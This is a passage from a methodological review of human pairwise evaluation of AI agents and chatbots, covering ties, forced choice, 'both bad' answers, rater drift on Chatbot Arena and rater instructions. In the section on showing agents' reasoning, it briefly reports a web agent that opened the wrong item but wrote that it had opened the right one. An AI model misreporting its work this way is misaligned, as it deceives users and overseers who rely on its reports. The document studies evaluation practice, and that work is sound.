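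The improvement was small. For the search models, the accuracy of Elo, the chess rating system, rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Averaged over the datasets, the relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and 0.5% for TrueSkill, the system that BASALT used.

To find out what makes draws more likely, Tang and colleagues had a language model rate 3,000 of the users' questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely for the least subjective ones, probably because any model can answer an easy question and two correct answers to a factual question look much the same. Draws were about equally common whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart, except that they were slightly rarer in the tenth of pairs with the widest rating gaps.

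Draws may still carry some information about whether two models are equal. The earlier arithmetic shows that when raters are noisy, even a real gap barely changes the chance of a tie in a single comparison. But Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties in Chatbot Arena are concentrated among pairs of models where people have little preference between the two. Lee measured that preference from many votes on the same two models, which averages out much of the noise. A high share of draws over hundreds of comparisons may therefore reveal more about two models than a single draw does.

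How often raters declare a draw probably depends on the task for agents too, but difficulty can have the opposite effect. Draws in the chatbot data were most common on easy questions, where both models succeed, whereas draws in BASALT were most common on the hardest tasks, where both agents often failed.

BASALT also ranked agents separately on each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't distort its rankings, as they can when one ranking combines thousands of different questions. This and the small gain for TrueSkill suggest that ignoring draws would have changed the BASALT rankings little. The warning matters more for benchmarks that combine many different tasks in one ranking.

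### The case for forcing a choice

In tests of picture quality, forced choice means that raters must pick one of two images even when the images don't differ at all, according to *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014), a survey of such tests. Researchers use forced choice to detect small differences in quality. *Comparison of Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2020), for example, used it for this reason when 25 people compared processed images.

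The reasoning is that a rater who feels unable to decide may still be right slightly more often than chance, and that this slight advantage adds up over many raters. It adds up slowly, however. Lee gives a standard formula for the number of decisive answers needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* ≈ 2.63/*δ*²

Here *δ* is the share of answers that favour the better side, minus one half. If 60% of answers favour one agent, *δ* is 0.10 and a study needs about 263 decisive answers. If 55% do, it needs about 1,050.

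A tie option reduces *n*, because ties don't count towards it. But it mostly removes the least certain answers, so the remaining answers favour the better episode more strongly. The table compares these two effects for a true gap of 0.2 points, with the same noise of 0.85 points as before.

| Rule for naming a winner | Better episode wins | Tie | Worse episode wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
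| Always | 59% | – | 41% | 304 |
| Only if the perceived gap is at least 0.5 points | 36% | 43% | 21% | 242 |
| Only if the perceived gap is at least 1.5 points | 6% | 91% | 2% | 555 |

When raters have a moderate threshold for declaring a tie, allowing ties and then discarding them takes a fifth fewer comparisons than forcing a choice. If raters had to choose in the pairs they would have called ties, they would pick the better episode only 53% of the time. Forcing a choice becomes more efficient only when raters are so cautious that they call nearly four fifths of pairs ties.

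Ties from raters who just want to finish quickly don't change this conclusion. Suppose a fifth of the answers come from people who haven't watched the videos. If they can tick "tie", researchers lose those answers and need 25% more comparisons. If they have to name a winner, they guess, which dilutes everyone else's preferences, and researchers need 56% more.

The remaining argument for forced choice is that it might make people look harder, but *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) cites evidence against forcing a choice. The study gave crowd workers a "not sure" button because earlier work had found that it reduces stress and fatigue. The paper also cites a study of hearing tests which concluded that forcing people to choose may make comparisons less efficient.

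Forced answers also make real preferences look weaker. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on consumer product tests, warns that people who can't tell two products apart choose by chance and so bias the results. If 40% of raters see no difference between two agents and four fifths of the others prefer the left one, a forced choice gives the left agent 68% of the votes. That figure alone doesn't show whether most raters had a mild preference or some had a clear one and the rest guessed.

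### Preferences between identical samples

Food researchers have measured how often people report a preference between two identical samples. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) reports such tests with more than 2,000 consumers. When people compared identical potato chips and could tick "no preference", only about 30% did so, wherever the option appeared on the answer sheet. The other 70% or so reported preferring one of the samples. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008), which covered chips, orange juice and cookies, most consumers also reported a preference between identical samples.

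A tie option therefore reduces invented preferences but doesn't eliminate them. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, call this tendency to report a preference "preference bias". The form's design affects the size of this bias. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three "no preference" options instead of one, up to about 60% of people chose one of them. A form for judging agents that offers "both bad" as well as "tie" may likewise get more answers without a winner simply because it has more options for them.

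Studies of agents can borrow the method by including some pairs in which both videos show the same episode. The answers give a baseline for how raters behave when the videos don't differ. Suppose that identical pairs produce 35% left, 30% tie and 35% right. If two different agents get the same split, the raters show no sign of preferring either. If the split is 45%, 10% and 45%, raters still favour neither agent overall, but fewer of them declare a tie than in the baseline, so the agents probably differ in a way that divides the raters.

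Identical pairs also show whether raters favour the left or the right side of the screen. Under forced choice, they can show only this, because guessing would also produce an even split.

The baseline needs a fair number of answers. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, found that one proposed test reports false differences too often unless the baseline comes from a very large sample, though they identify other tests that work with ordinary sample sizes. If BASALT had used 5% of its comparisons for identical pairs, it would have collected about 150 answers for about $570. A tie rate of 30% would then have had a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or about 15 points if measured separately for each task. A separate baseline for each task would be useful because the rate of invented preferences varies between kinds of food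 and may well vary between tasks.

Researchers can also use the baseline to check individual raters. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using identical pairs to find and remove consumers who avoid the "no preference" answer. One identical pair per rater is too few, because most people in the food studies named a favourite when given one. Researchers need several pairs to distinguish a rater who never declares a tie from one who made an ordinary slip. The image study with 25 observers used the opposite check, five pairs in which one image was plainly better, to catch people who weren't doing the task properly.

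Unlike with potato chips, a rater may recognise that two videos are exact copies and answer "tie" for that reason alone. The study would then underestimate how often raters invent preferences. Showing two different runs by the same agent from the same starting point avoids this. Raters can have good reasons to prefer one run to the other, but over many such pairs they should choose each side of the screen about equally often.

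Written reasons can't replace identical pairs. The BASALT organisers required a justification of at least 100 characters, which they found helped remove careless answers. But people can explain choices they never made. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes an experiment in which people chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again and explained it. The researchers had secretly swapped the jams or teas, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. A fluent account of why the left agent was better is therefore weak evidence that the rater preferred it.

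### Graded answers

A compromise is to let raters say that one episode is only slightly better. A forced choice keeps 64% of the information about a small gap between two episodes, and adding a tie can raise this to 81%. A scale with four answers ("left is clearly better", "left is slightly better", "right is slightly better" and "right is clearly better") can raise it to 88%, close to the 92% for five answers.

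Researchers can also simplify graded answers later. In *Subjective visualization experiences* (2023), people compared charts on a graded scale for readability and trustworthiness. Reducing each answer to a winner hardly changed the results, but the researchers had to collect the grades to find that out.

Another option is to ask for scores and use a preference to break ties. For *SAM Audio* (2025), a model for picking out sounds in recordings, raters scored two outputs side by side and then said which they preferred. They agreed with each other more than when they gave only scores or only preferences, and the difference between the two scores grew by about 0.15 points on average. Each item took about two minutes, compared with one minute for a preference alone. The larger differences aren't necessarily more accurate, because a rater who must break a tie may adjust the scores to match the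 preference, and would presumably do the same after inventing a preference between identical outputs.

A five-step scale with a tie in the middle and a separate "cannot tell" answer is a reasonable choice for most agent studies. Separate questions about each dimension are still needed to detect differences that cancel out overall, as when one agent is better on one dimension and worse on another.

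Automatic tests of success also produce many ties. When Diaz (2026) compared agents on the same tasks in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, the agents tied 74.9% of the time on success alone, but only about 35% of the time when the comparison also covered how quickly each agent made progress. Raters who answer only whether each agent succeeded will miss the same differences, which is a good reason to ask them about more than success.

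## Recording that neither agent did anything relevant

Some comparison forms let raters answer that both episodes are bad, or that neither agent did anything relevant to the question. Researchers often count these answers as ties because the rater hasn't picked a winner. But unlike a tie, which records how the episodes compare, raters giving these answers judge each episode on its own. The answers are therefore absolute ratings, and have the problems that researchers use comparisons to avoid.

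### How an absolute verdict enters a comparison

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give a simple model of how people use a "both bad" answer. They wrote it for people who compare two chatbot replies, but it works just as well for episodes. Let *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> be the quality that a rater sees in the two episodes, and let *r* be the rater's acceptance threshold (written *b* earlier). Then:

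- if max(*q*<sub>A</sub>, *q*<sub>B</sub>) < *r*, the rater answers "both bad";
- otherwise the rater compares, and A wins if *q*<sub>A</sub> > *q*<sub>B</sub>.

The model does not include ties, but they are easy to add. A rater declares a tie when at least one episode reaches *r* and the gap between the two is too small to name a winner.

If both agents improve by one point, the gap between them stays the same, so a tie or a win doesn't change. However, "both bad" may become a tie or a win.

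For the same reason, a rater's leniency no longer cancels out. In the earlier waterfall pair, the left episode deserves a 3 and the right one a 2. If the threshold is 2.5, a rater who is strict by 0.8 points judges them to be worth 2.2 and 1.2 and answers "both bad", while a rater who is generous by 0.8 judges them to be worth 3.8 and 2.8 and answers "left". These answers count as a disagreement, even though both raters think the left episode is better by one point.

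The model also assumes that raters check the threshold first. Some may look for a winner first and tick "both bad" only if they can't find one, so the share of "both bad" answers can depend on how many raters of each kind a study has.

### What the answer means in different forms

Zheng and colleagues call the fourth answer on their Minecraft form "both are bad" in the main text, while their appendix on the rating website describes it as neither agent having taken relevant actions. These are probably two descriptions of one button, since the appendix mentions no separate question about the overall winner.

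If both agents stood still, which description raters saw makes little difference for task progress, because an agent that does nothing relevant makes no progress. For most other dimensions, one description can be true and the other false.

| Dimension | What it covers | A pair with no relevant action that isn't bad |
|---|---|---|
| Error recognition | Noticing and correcting errors | Neither agent made an error. |
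| Action control | Avoiding unnecessary actions | Both agents stood still. |
| Material usage | Choosing and using materials | The task was to find a forest, which needs no materials. |
| Creative attempts | Trying new approaches | The task was to mine dirt, and both agents simply dug. |

Error recognition is the most awkward case. The answer "neither took relevant actions" covers both the best and the worst pairs. It is true if neither agent made an error, because there was nothing to correct, and also if both agents got stuck behind a fence and never noticed, because neither corrected anything. "Both are bad" fits only the second pair, and a rater who sees two flawless episodes would have to call them a tie. When one agent plays flawlessly and the other falls into a river and climbs out, raters may reasonably disagree about which was better at recognising errors.

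The automatic judge in the same study has a similar problem. It scores each dimension on five levels from "very poor" to "excellent", with no option for situations that never arose. On the benchmark's simple tasks, an agent called STEVE-1 averaged 31.4% for task progress but only 13.1% for error recognition and 6.4% for creative attempts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current agents are weak on the last two. That may well be true, but if the judge gives low scores to episodes that had nothing to correct, part of the apparent weakness comes from the scale. The judge's scores for error recognition did correlate with people's (0.68), but the correlation doesn't show how either the judge or people scored episodes without errors.

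BASALT's waterfall form has an "N/A" answer for questions that don't apply, but on the question of which player chose the better location, raters must select "Draw" rather than "N/A" if neither player created a waterfall.

As with the pen task, users of the data from Milani and colleagues can check the yes-or-no answers about each player to see whether a draw on location means that both players built a waterfall or that neither did. This check is imperfect because the form requires only the overall verdict and the written reason, so an empty box may mean that the player built nothing or that the rater skipped the question.

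The form for the house-building task asks which player built the better-looking house but doesn't say what to answer if neither built one, so raters have to choose between "Draw" and "N/A" themselves.

Another question on the house form asks which player was better at removing unnecessary blocks "or never placing unnecessary blocks". Unlike the error-recognition question, this wording gives a player who makes no mistakes as much credit as one who repairs them. But it also gives credit to an agent that stands still, since that agent never places an unnecessary block. Milani and colleagues recognise this kind of effect and suggest checking that an agent that acts at random scores poorly on every question except the one about causing the least harm.

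Christiano and colleagues let raters call a pair a tie or answer "can't tell", and left the "can't tell" pairs out of the training data. They offered no "both bad" answer, but they wrote a rule for agents that did nothing relevant. In the Atari games, a clip sometimes began after the agent had died, and raters were to treat this as average play. A dead agent therefore loses to one that shoots an enemy ship, beats one that gets shot, and ties with another dead agent.

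This rule keeps every pair comparable because the researchers decided in advance what value to give inaction. "Average" suits a two-second clip in which the agent had no chance to act. It would be a strange value for a Minecraft agent that had two buckets of water and could have acted, but stood still for five minutes.

The clearest wording for a "neither" answer comes from research on people who play games. In *Rating vs. Preference*, Yannakakis and Hallam had 36 adults play pairs of short maze games and report on feelings such as fun, frustration and boredom. For each feeling, players chose one of four answers: the first game felt more frustrating, the second did, both felt equally frustrating, or neither felt frustrating. The last answer means only that the feeling was absent, which is bad if the feeling is fun and good if it is boredom.

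In a second experiment, 76 children had to choose which of two games was more fun. They had also scored each game for fun, and the scores were equal in 35 of 105 pairs. The forced choices alone could not have revealed these ties, or whether the tied games were equally enjoyable or equally dull. Yannakakis and Hallam analysed only clear preferences, so their results don't show how people used "neither".

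The table shows how each form would treat a question about the better waterfall location when neither agent built a waterfall.

| Form | Answers that name no winner | What the rater would record |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, main text | Tie; both are bad | Both are bad |
| Zheng and colleagues, appendix | Tie; neither took relevant actions | Neither took relevant actions |
| Milani and colleagues | Draw; N/A | Draw, as instructed |
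| Christiano and colleagues | Tie; can't tell | Tie, if the clips look about the same |
| Yannakakis and Hallam | Both equally; neither | Neither |

### What disappears when failures count as draws

Suppose agent A makes a waterfall in 20% of its episodes and agent B in 10%, independently of each other. Suppose also that raters look only at whether there is a waterfall, and answer "draw" whenever both agents succeed or both fail. Both fail in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs. The right-hand column of the table gives the same calculation for two much better agents.

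| | A succeeds in 20%, B in 10% | A succeeds in 90%, B in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Only A makes a waterfall | 18% | 18% |
| Only B makes a waterfall | 8% | 8% |
| Both do | 2% | 72% |
| Neither does | 72% | 2% |
| A's score, if a draw is half a win | 55% | 55% |
| A's share of pairs with exactly one success | 69% | 69% |

Counting draws as half a win gives A a score of 18% + 74%/2 = 55%, and ignoring draws gives 18/26 = 69%. Both scores are the same for the agents on the left, which nearly always fail, and the agents on the right, which nearly always succeed, so neither shows which kind the raters watched.

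If a draw is worth half a win, A's score is always 50% plus half the difference between the two success rates, so it doesn't depend on how high those rates are overall. Ignoring draws has the same weakness. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins, 18 to 8, equals the ratio of the two agents' odds of success, and pairs of agents with very different success rates can share that ratio.

The assumption that the agents succeed independently affects only the second figure, A's share of the pairs with exactly one success. In BASALT both agents start from the same place, so an easy cliff may help both. In the extreme case, B succeeds only where A does. Then A alone succeeds in 10% of pairs, both succeed in 10% and neither does in 80%. A's score is still 55%, but its share of the pairs with exactly one success rises to 100%.

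A separate answer for "neither made a waterfall" distinguishes the two columns. In 20 pairs, raters would choose it about 14 times for the weak agents and usually at most once for the strong ones. The answers also give the success rates. Among the weak agents, A succeeds whenever the answer is "A" or "tie", so its rate is 18% + 2% = 20%, and B succeeds whenever it is "B" or "tie", so its rate is 10%.

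That calculation gives the wrong success rates if raters pick the more beautiful of two successful waterfalls. For the weak agents the error is small, because both succeed in only 2% of pairs. For the strong agents, both succeed in 72% of pairs, and each of those pairs would be recorded as a win for one agent. If these wins split evenly, A would seem to succeed 54% of the time and B 44%, when the true rates are 90% and 80%. Researchers can use the fourth answer to count shared failures, but it can't replace a question about whether each agent succeeded.

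### How voters' standards rose on Chatbot Arena

If "both bad" depends on a threshold, its meaning changes whenever the threshold moves. Chen and colleagues tested for this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies from two anonymous models. Voters can say that either reply is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad. Between May 2023 and August 2024, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so pooling the two as draws mixes groups of nearly equal size.

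Companies often update a model without changing its name, so the researchers kept only votes between two models that stayed the same. These models were either dated versions that the developers had promised not to alter or models whose weights anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. The researchers compared each pair only with itself at other times, so that the arrival of better or worse models couldn't affect the result.

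| Outcome for the same pair of models | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One reply wins | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

People rejected both replies more often over time, even though the models hadn't changed. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-to-late 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

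Voters who did choose a winner chose the stronger model about as often as before. During 2024, rejections of both replies became about 14 percentage points more common, whereas the stronger model's share of wins probably moved by less than 2 points in either direction (the 95% interval is ±1.9). In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points during the first months and then levelled off. Few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of early models.

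The threshold model doesn't guarantee that the stronger model's share of wins stays stable when the threshold rises. A higher threshold removes pairs in which both replies were mediocre, so the share would fall if the stronger model had won those pairs unusually often. The stable share in 2024 is therefore a finding about how people compared the replies. It also counts against the idea that voters had become careless, because carelessness would have pulled the share towards one half.

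The flat line for ties is harder to interpret, because a rising threshold should remove some ties between mediocre replies as well as some wins. If it reduced both in proportion, ties would have fallen by about 0.4 points a month. The estimated change is −0.09 points a month with a standard error of 0.22, so the data don't exclude such a fall.

### Whether the voters changed or their questions did

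Voters on Chatbot Arena write their own questions, and harder questions would also produce more bad replies. Chen and colleagues adjusted for each question's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty labels, and still found a rise of 1.63 points a month. For easy English questions, the rise was 1.30 points. They also checked whether website redesigns or changes in how companies ran the models could explain the rise. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the estimate ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

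The rise could also have come from new voters with higher standards replacing more easily pleased ones. To test this, the researchers followed 24,508 voters who came back over at least a month. Individual voters' use of "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. The strictest test, which compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair of models more than a month apart, gave a rise of 2.30 points a month, but from only 11,642 votes and with a standard error of 0.68.

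Newcomers' standards rose too. With each later month of arrival, people's first vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both replies. They hadn't voted on the site before, so they presumably developed these standards by using AI elsewhere. Encountering a strong model once didn't make a voter's next verdict harsher, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

The study has several weaknesses. It identifies voters by their network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office. The log doesn't contain the questions, so the researchers had to rely on labels. They calculate that question features the labels missed would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the rise away, or 2.7 times as much under a less favourable assumption. The data cover more than 15 months, but 92% of the votes come from 2024, and half of them concern pairs that voters judged over about two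 months or less, so the long trend is mostly made up of shorter ones. Among the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

The votes also can't show whether people demanded more or noticed more. A voter who has learned to spot invented references sees lower quality in the same reply, which affects their vote in the same way as a higher threshold. The difference matters little when interpreting the numbers, because both are changes in the voter rather than the model.

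People who judge agents may not behave in the same way. The study covers written replies to questions that voters chose themselves, and its data end in August 2024. Raters of agents usually get a fixed task and written instructions, which may keep their standards steadier. BASALT collected its judgements within about three months, so even if its raters had changed as fast as Arena's voters, a "both bad" share would have shifted by only about 5 points. The risk is greater for a benchmark that runs for years and compares the failure rates of new agents with those of old ones.

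### Correcting for a changing standard

Chen and colleagues show that an evaluation can remove most of the drift if it keeps some unchanged models in use. They took 18 unchanged models with many votes. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company that watched only its own model would therefore have concluded that the model was getting worse. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that from the model's own figures. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

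This shows that the drift was common to nearly all models. It doesn't show that voters caused the drift, because harder questions would also affect all models at once and the subtraction would remove that effect too. The cause doesn't matter for correcting a score.

The method should work even better with recordings of agents, because a saved episode contains the same task, starting point and behaviour each time, while an unchanged chatbot still gets new questions every month. Suppose raters call 30% of a set of old pairs "both bad" in one year and 38% of the same pairs in the next, when they also call 35% of the new agents' pairs "both bad". On the old standard, the new agents' figure is 35% − 8% = 27%. The new agents are then slightly better than the old ones, although they would look worse if the raw figures of 30% and 35% were compared.

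The correction needs a lot of answers. If the two years' answers are independent, a difference of 8 points has a margin of error of about 9 points with 200 old pairs in each year, and about 4 points with 1,000. Showing raters the same pairs in both years should reduce the margin, since some of the variation comes from differences between pairs.

Chen and colleagues advise against removing the drift entirely. If people now need more from an AI system than they did a year ago, a measure of satisfaction should reflect that. They suggest publishing both the current figure and the corrected one.

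### Asking about each episode separately

A form can avoid most of these problems by asking about preference and acceptability separately. Chen and colleagues propose asking for a forced choice on every pair and, in a separate question, whether the replies are acceptable. For agents, the comparison can keep its tie option, but the acceptability question should cover each episode separately, since one may be acceptable and the other not. A rater can then record that the left episode is better and that both are failures, which a single row of buttons doesn't allow.

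The extra question should be as factual as the task permits. A rater's expectations affect their judgement of whether a waterfall exists much less than their judgement of whether an episode is "bad", so answers to the factual question should drift less. The Arena votes can't test this, because the site's only button for rejecting both responses was "both are bad".

For dimensions such as error recognition, raters need to say first whether the agent made an error and then whether it corrected the error. Suppose agent A makes an error in 10 of 50 episodes and corrects 5 of them, while agent B makes one in 40 of 50 and corrects 24. B corrects a larger share of its errors (60% against 50%) but leaves an error uncorrected in 16 episodes, compared with 5 for A. A rater who has to name the agent with better "error recognition" could defend either answer, and someone who reads only the winner wouldn't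 know whether the rater chose it for correcting a larger share of its errors or for leaving fewer uncorrected.

If the form has room for only one row of buttons, "neither agent attempted this" is a better label than "both bad", because raters who find both attempts poor can still choose the better one. The label should also make clear whether it covers agents that had no occasion to act, or the form should have a separate "not applicable" answer for them.

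## Preparing the episodes, the instructions and the raters

A rater can prefer one recording for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as an easier starting point or the recording's position on the screen. Researchers can remove many of these influences before rating begins. Instructions and training are harder to get right, because they can make raters agree without making their answers more useful.

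### Making two recordings comparable

Both episodes in a comparison should come from the same task and the same starting conditions. Otherwise an agent may win because it started somewhere easier, such as next to a good cliff. For BASALT, Milani and colleagues matched the task and the starting conditions, using about ten Minecraft worlds per task. Zheng and colleagues matched only the task. They recorded people playing each task in three different worlds, so a random pair could compare an attempt in an easy world with one in a hard world.

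Matching helps more when the starting point accounts for more of an agent's luck. With the earlier figures for noise and luck, the difference between one rater's scores for two episodes has a variance of 2.72. If the starting point accounts for half of the luck, matching reduces this to 1.72, so a study needs 37% fewer pairs. However, matching can't make ten worlds representative, and adding raters doesn't remove the advantage of an agent that happens to suit those ten.

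Raters shouldn't know which agent they are watching, or they may judge its developer's reputation instead of its behaviour. The BASALT form called the two agents "left player" and "right player". The judges knew that the players were competing, and Milani and colleagues suggest that this may have made the judges' comments kinder.

Lù and colleagues showed their experts each web agent's reasoning beside its actions. This makes an agent's identity harder to hide, because a model's writing style can reveal it. The reasoning can also mislead raters. In one case, a user asked an agent to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had opened the right one, and an automatic judge accepted the claim. People might make the same mistake, so it is safer to show them the reasoning only after they have judged whether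 the task succeeded.

The side on which each agent's video appears should be randomised because some raters lean towards one side. Suppose the left video wins 54% of decisive answers between two equal agents. If agent A is always on the left, a study with about 1,650 decisive answers has a 90% chance of finding A better. Random placement cancels out this bias on average. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, randomised which of two AI systems' work was labelled "A" and which "B". This also randomised the reading order, since raters spent 20 to 30 minutes on the material labelled "A" before they opened "B".

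Both videos should play at the same fixed speed. At double speed, hesitations look shorter and camera movements look jerkier, which could change a verdict on how human-like a player is. Both agents should also have the same time limit, but cutting the videos to equal length would be a mistake in the waterfall task because the photograph comes at the end. The shorter video can hold its last frame instead.

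A fixed speed also lets researchers check whether raters watched the videos. Milani and colleagues budgeted 15 minutes for each BASALT answer, and workers took about five. They may still have watched carefully, because two videos can play at once and many episodes end early. On the house task, however, agents had up to 12 minutes, while raters spent just over six on average, including the time to answer the questions. Anyone who judged a full-length house video in six minutes must have skipped parts of it or watched it faster than normal. A log of which parts each rater played would show how often this happened.

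### Choosing which pairs to show

The simplest method is to draw pairs at random, as Zheng and colleagues did. BASALT chose pairs adaptively, using its rating system, TrueSkill, which tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of each agent's skill. The method picks the pairs that would reduce this uncertainty most, which avoids paying people for comparisons with an obvious result, such as a human expert against an agent that presses random keys.

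A drawback of adaptive selection is that it changes the overall mix of the raters' answers. Suppose there are 17 competitors, as in BASALT, and each is 0.2 points better than the next. Raters perceive gaps with the same noise as before (0.85 points) and declare a tie when they perceive a gap of less than 0.5 points. With random pairs, they declare a tie 22% of the time. If the same raters judge the same competitors but see only neighbours in the ranking, which make up 12% of all possible pairs, the tie rate rises to 43%.

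Adaptive studies show raters mostly close pairs, which produce more ties and more disagreement. Their tie rates and rater agreement therefore can't be compared with those from studies that used random pairs. One solution is to draw a tenth of the pairs at random and calculate both figures from those alone, while the ranking is still based mostly on the adaptive pairs.

### Wording the questions

On BASALT's waterfall form, the factual questions came first, then the dimensions, and then the overall verdict. This order is sensible because a rater who has just recorded that only the left player made a waterfall is less likely to forget it when judging the photograph. But raters also read in the instructions that the specific questions "may help you decide" who did better overall, which could lead some of them to count up the dimensions instead of weighing the episodes as a whole. Researchers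 could test for this by giving a random half of raters the overall question first.

The separate dimensions showed where the winning team's agent, GoUp, fell short. It made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' rate, but was much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. On the cave task, it searched where caves were likely but still had trouble finding them. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector may have been the weak part.

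BASALT let its raters decide how much each dimension counted, whereas Zhou and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, at 15% to 30% for each of five dimensions. The winner of a dimension received its full weight, and a tie split the weight equally.

The choice of weights can decide the result. In the running example, the left agent wins on the waterfall, the right agent wins on movement, and they tie on the picture. With weights of 50% for the waterfall, 30% for the picture and 20% for movement, the left agent gets 65 points out of 100: 50 for the waterfall and 15 for the tie. If the waterfall and movement swap weights, it gets 35 and loses. Fixed weights at least make this choice visible, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they set theirs by rule of thumb. A study can check whether the weights match raters' own priorities by also asking for an overall verdict.

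The experts who worked with Lù and colleagues answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 1,302 recordings:

- "Was the sequence of actions successful in achieving the goal?"
- "Did the agent perform unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects?"
- Did the agent go round in a loop of actions that brought it no closer to the goal?

Rating success and side effects separately is useful because an agent that buys the requested product and several others has succeeded but also done harm. A question about repetition lets raters report an agent that keeps clicking a disabled button.

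The wording is ambiguous in some cases. If an agent puts an unwanted product in the cart and then removes it, one expert could say that this "could lead" to a side effect, and another could say that it didn't. It would be more precise to ask whether the agent changed anything the user hadn't asked it to and, if so, whether it undid the change.

The instructions also need to define "successful". In one recording, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found it and put it in the cart but never bought it. In another, the agent found the driving time the user wanted, then reported that the task was impossible. Automatic judges marked both as successful. Instructions can prevent such errors by stating what must be true at the end, for example that the order has gone through or that the user has received the answer.

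Lù and colleagues used six experts, all web agent researchers, who settled disagreements by discussion. This produces one clear answer for each recording, but the original answers are still worth keeping because they show which questions people interpret differently.

Scores need written criteria even more than yes-or-no answers do, since nothing in the number 3 tells a rater what it stands for. Zheng and colleagues found that their automatic judge did worse without criteria for each specific task. They didn't run this test on people, but people face the same problem. A scale for the waterfall task could look like this:

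| Score | What the episode shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The player makes no waterfall and photographs none. |
| 2 | The player tries to make a waterfall and fails, or photographs a natural one. |
| 3 | The player makes a waterfall but doesn't photograph it. |
| 4 | The player makes a waterfall and photographs it, with a clear flaw such as a poor angle. |
| 5 | The player makes an attractive waterfall and takes a good picture of it. |

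This scale ranks a waterfall the agent built but didn't photograph above a good picture of a natural one, which reflects a decision about priorities. Raters may disagree with that decision, but it is written down where they can see it.

### Selecting and training the raters

BASALT recruited online workers who had completed at least 10,000 tasks and had 99% of them accepted. The workers then took a short quiz on Minecraft, which they passed if they correctly ticked or left blank at least 65% of the boxes. Zheng and colleagues adapted the quiz and raised the pass mark to 75%. Their version has 25 boxes, so someone ticking at random would reach 65% about one time in twenty and 75% less than one time in a hundred.

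All of their raters passed, so the quiz excluded nobody. It tests only knowledge of the game, such as whether sheep can hurt a player. That knowledge helps a rater understand what is happening on the screen, but it is weak evidence of whether they can judge a photograph or will watch to the end. A few practice episodes with known answers would test this more directly.

Milani and colleagues found BASALT's careless raters later, by looking for duplicates and irrelevant text in the written reasons. They removed 417 answers, 12% of the total. This method catches people who paste the same sentence into every form, but misses anyone who writes a plausible sentence after watching ten seconds of video. A worker can now have an AI model write that sentence.

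A few workers can also supply a large share of the data. About ten of BASALT's 65 workers gave more than 100 answers each, together at least a third of the total, and the busiest gave about a tenth. If that person had misread a question, up to a tenth of the answers to it would have been affected. A cap on answers per worker limits this risk.

Zhou and colleagues trained their raters much more thoroughly. They studied EvalAgent, an AI assistant that writes plans and code for evaluating other agents, so their three experts compared documents and programs rather than recordings. Each expert had two hours of training, five practice items and a calibration round, in which raters judge trial items and agree on how to apply the criteria. Their instructions were to "declare a tie only when approaches are genuinely equivalent". Two experts gave the same answer about 97% of the time.

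It isn't clear how much of this agreement came from the training. The study had no untrained group, and the experts preferred EvalAgent in about 80% of comparisons, which suggests that many of the choices were easy.

Training on this scale is more worthwhile when each person will judge a lot. Each expert spent about 45 hours judging 40 cases, at 68 minutes per case, so two hours of training added less than 5%. Training BASALT's 65 workers for two hours each would have taken 130 hours, nearly half as long as all the judging. With many occasional raters, a ten-minute introduction with three or four worked examples is more realistic.

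### How instructions change preferences

The best evidence on how far instructions can shift raters' answers comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements and relies on an assumption about how people choose between two episodes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose in line with the assumption, rather than looking for an assumption that fits people, as researchers usually do.

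The participants learned the rules and scoring of a simple delivery game in which a vehicle moves across a grid. They then saw pairs of short paths with the same starting point and length, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers tried to steer them towards one of two rules for choosing. Under *partial return*, people prefer the path that collects more points. Under *regret*, they prefer the path whose moves come closer to the best possible play.

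The two rules can favour different paths. Suppose each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. The goal is ten moves away, and each clip shows three moves.

| Path | Points in the clip | Best final score still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
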